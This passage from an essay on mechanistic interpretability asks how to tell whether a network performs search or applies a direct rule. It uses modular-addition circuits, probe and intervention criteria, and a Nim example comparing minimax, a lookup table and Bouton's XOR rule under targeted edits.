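Sometimes two explanations of a network fit because both are true. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a second method for modular addition, called "pizza", alongside the "clock" method above, and notes that a network can run several such methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that changing the training settings can change which mechanism a network learns. Different circuits can also carry out the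 same algorithm, as *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out. These disagreements matter to the question of search only if the network compares candidates under one explanation and not under another. Clock and pizza don't differ in this way, because both are direct rules.

To show that a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The second paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* by Sutter and colleagues, proves that if this mapping can be any function, almost any network counts as implementing almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also found mappings that worked perfectly for language models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

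When the table-based Nim program faces heaps of 3, 4 and 5, its memory holds little besides the position. A sufficiently elaborate mapping could take that position, run minimax on it, and output whether each of the twelve moves wins. If that were enough for representation, the table would "represent" the outcome of every move, even though the mapping did the searching.

The usual reply is that a mapping must be simple and must predict the effects of changing the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues included both conditions in their 2024 definition of a plan. A simple model, such as a linear classifier, must be able to read the plan from the activations, and editing the activations must change the agent's behavior in the way the same classifier predicts. Neither condition is enough alone. Ma and Rui's probes were simple and accurate, but in most models the information they read had no effect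 on the rhyme. An unrestricted mapping can pass the intervention test because it can translate any proposed edit into whatever change to the network gives the right output.

This reply seems right, though there is no agreed standard for "simple", and a strict limit will miss some real mechanisms. For example, the 2024 probes missed the competing routes that the Sokoban network held. A simple mapping that passes both tests is therefore good evidence for a mechanism, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the mechanism is absent.

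### Telling the three Nim programs apart

The three Nim programs make the same move in every position, but they respond differently to edits. Facing 3, 4 and 5, each of them reduces the first heap to 1. Suppose someone can change one value inside each program before it moves:

| Edit | Minimax | Table | Bouton's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1, 4, 5 as a win for whoever moves next | Reduces the 3 to 2 | Has no such mark | Has no such mark |
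| Change the stored move for 3, 4, 5 | Has no stored move | Makes the new move, in this position only | Has no stored move |
| Change the XOR total from 2 to 3 | Has no total | Has no total | Takes the whole heap of 3 |

The first edit works on minimax because the program chooses moves by their predicted results. After the edit, reducing the 3 to 1 appears to give the opponent a win. The only winning move from 2, 4, 5 was to 1, 4, 5, so the program now counts 2, 4, 5 as lost for the player who faces it. It therefore reduces the 3 to 2 and leaves the opponent that position. An observer who knows the algorithm can predict this exact mistake.

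Changing one table entry does not have all the effects of changing the mark in minimax. The only winning move from 1, 4, 6 also leads to 1, 4, 5, so if minimax treats 1, 4, 5 as a win whenever it comes up, its move from 1, 4, 6 changes along with its move from 3, 4, 5. Changing the table's entry for 3, 4, 5 leaves its entry for 1, 4, 6 as it was. A critic could still claim that the table contains the mark, because the entry for 3, 4, 5 gives the move to 1, 4, 5 and could be read as "1, 4, 5 is lost." Any change to that entry would then count as a change to the mark. To match minimax, the critic could list all the other entries to change at the same time, but working out that list requires doing the minimax calculation outside the table.

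This test is harder to apply to a trained network because researchers must first find the values to edit. The digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves like a table entry that many inputs share. The five frequencies in the modular-addition network behave like Bouton's total, since changing them affects sums throughout the table. The Sokoban edits are closer to the change in minimax, because when the researchers marked one route as unused, the agent completed another and followed it.

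The nearest equivalent in language models so far is suppressing "rabbit" and getting "habit". That edit removes a candidate, while the Nim edit leaves the candidate in place and changes its predicted result. To show search within a forward pass, an experimenter would need to make "rabbit" seem to lead to a bad line, leave the word itself active, and find that the model chose a different rhyme.
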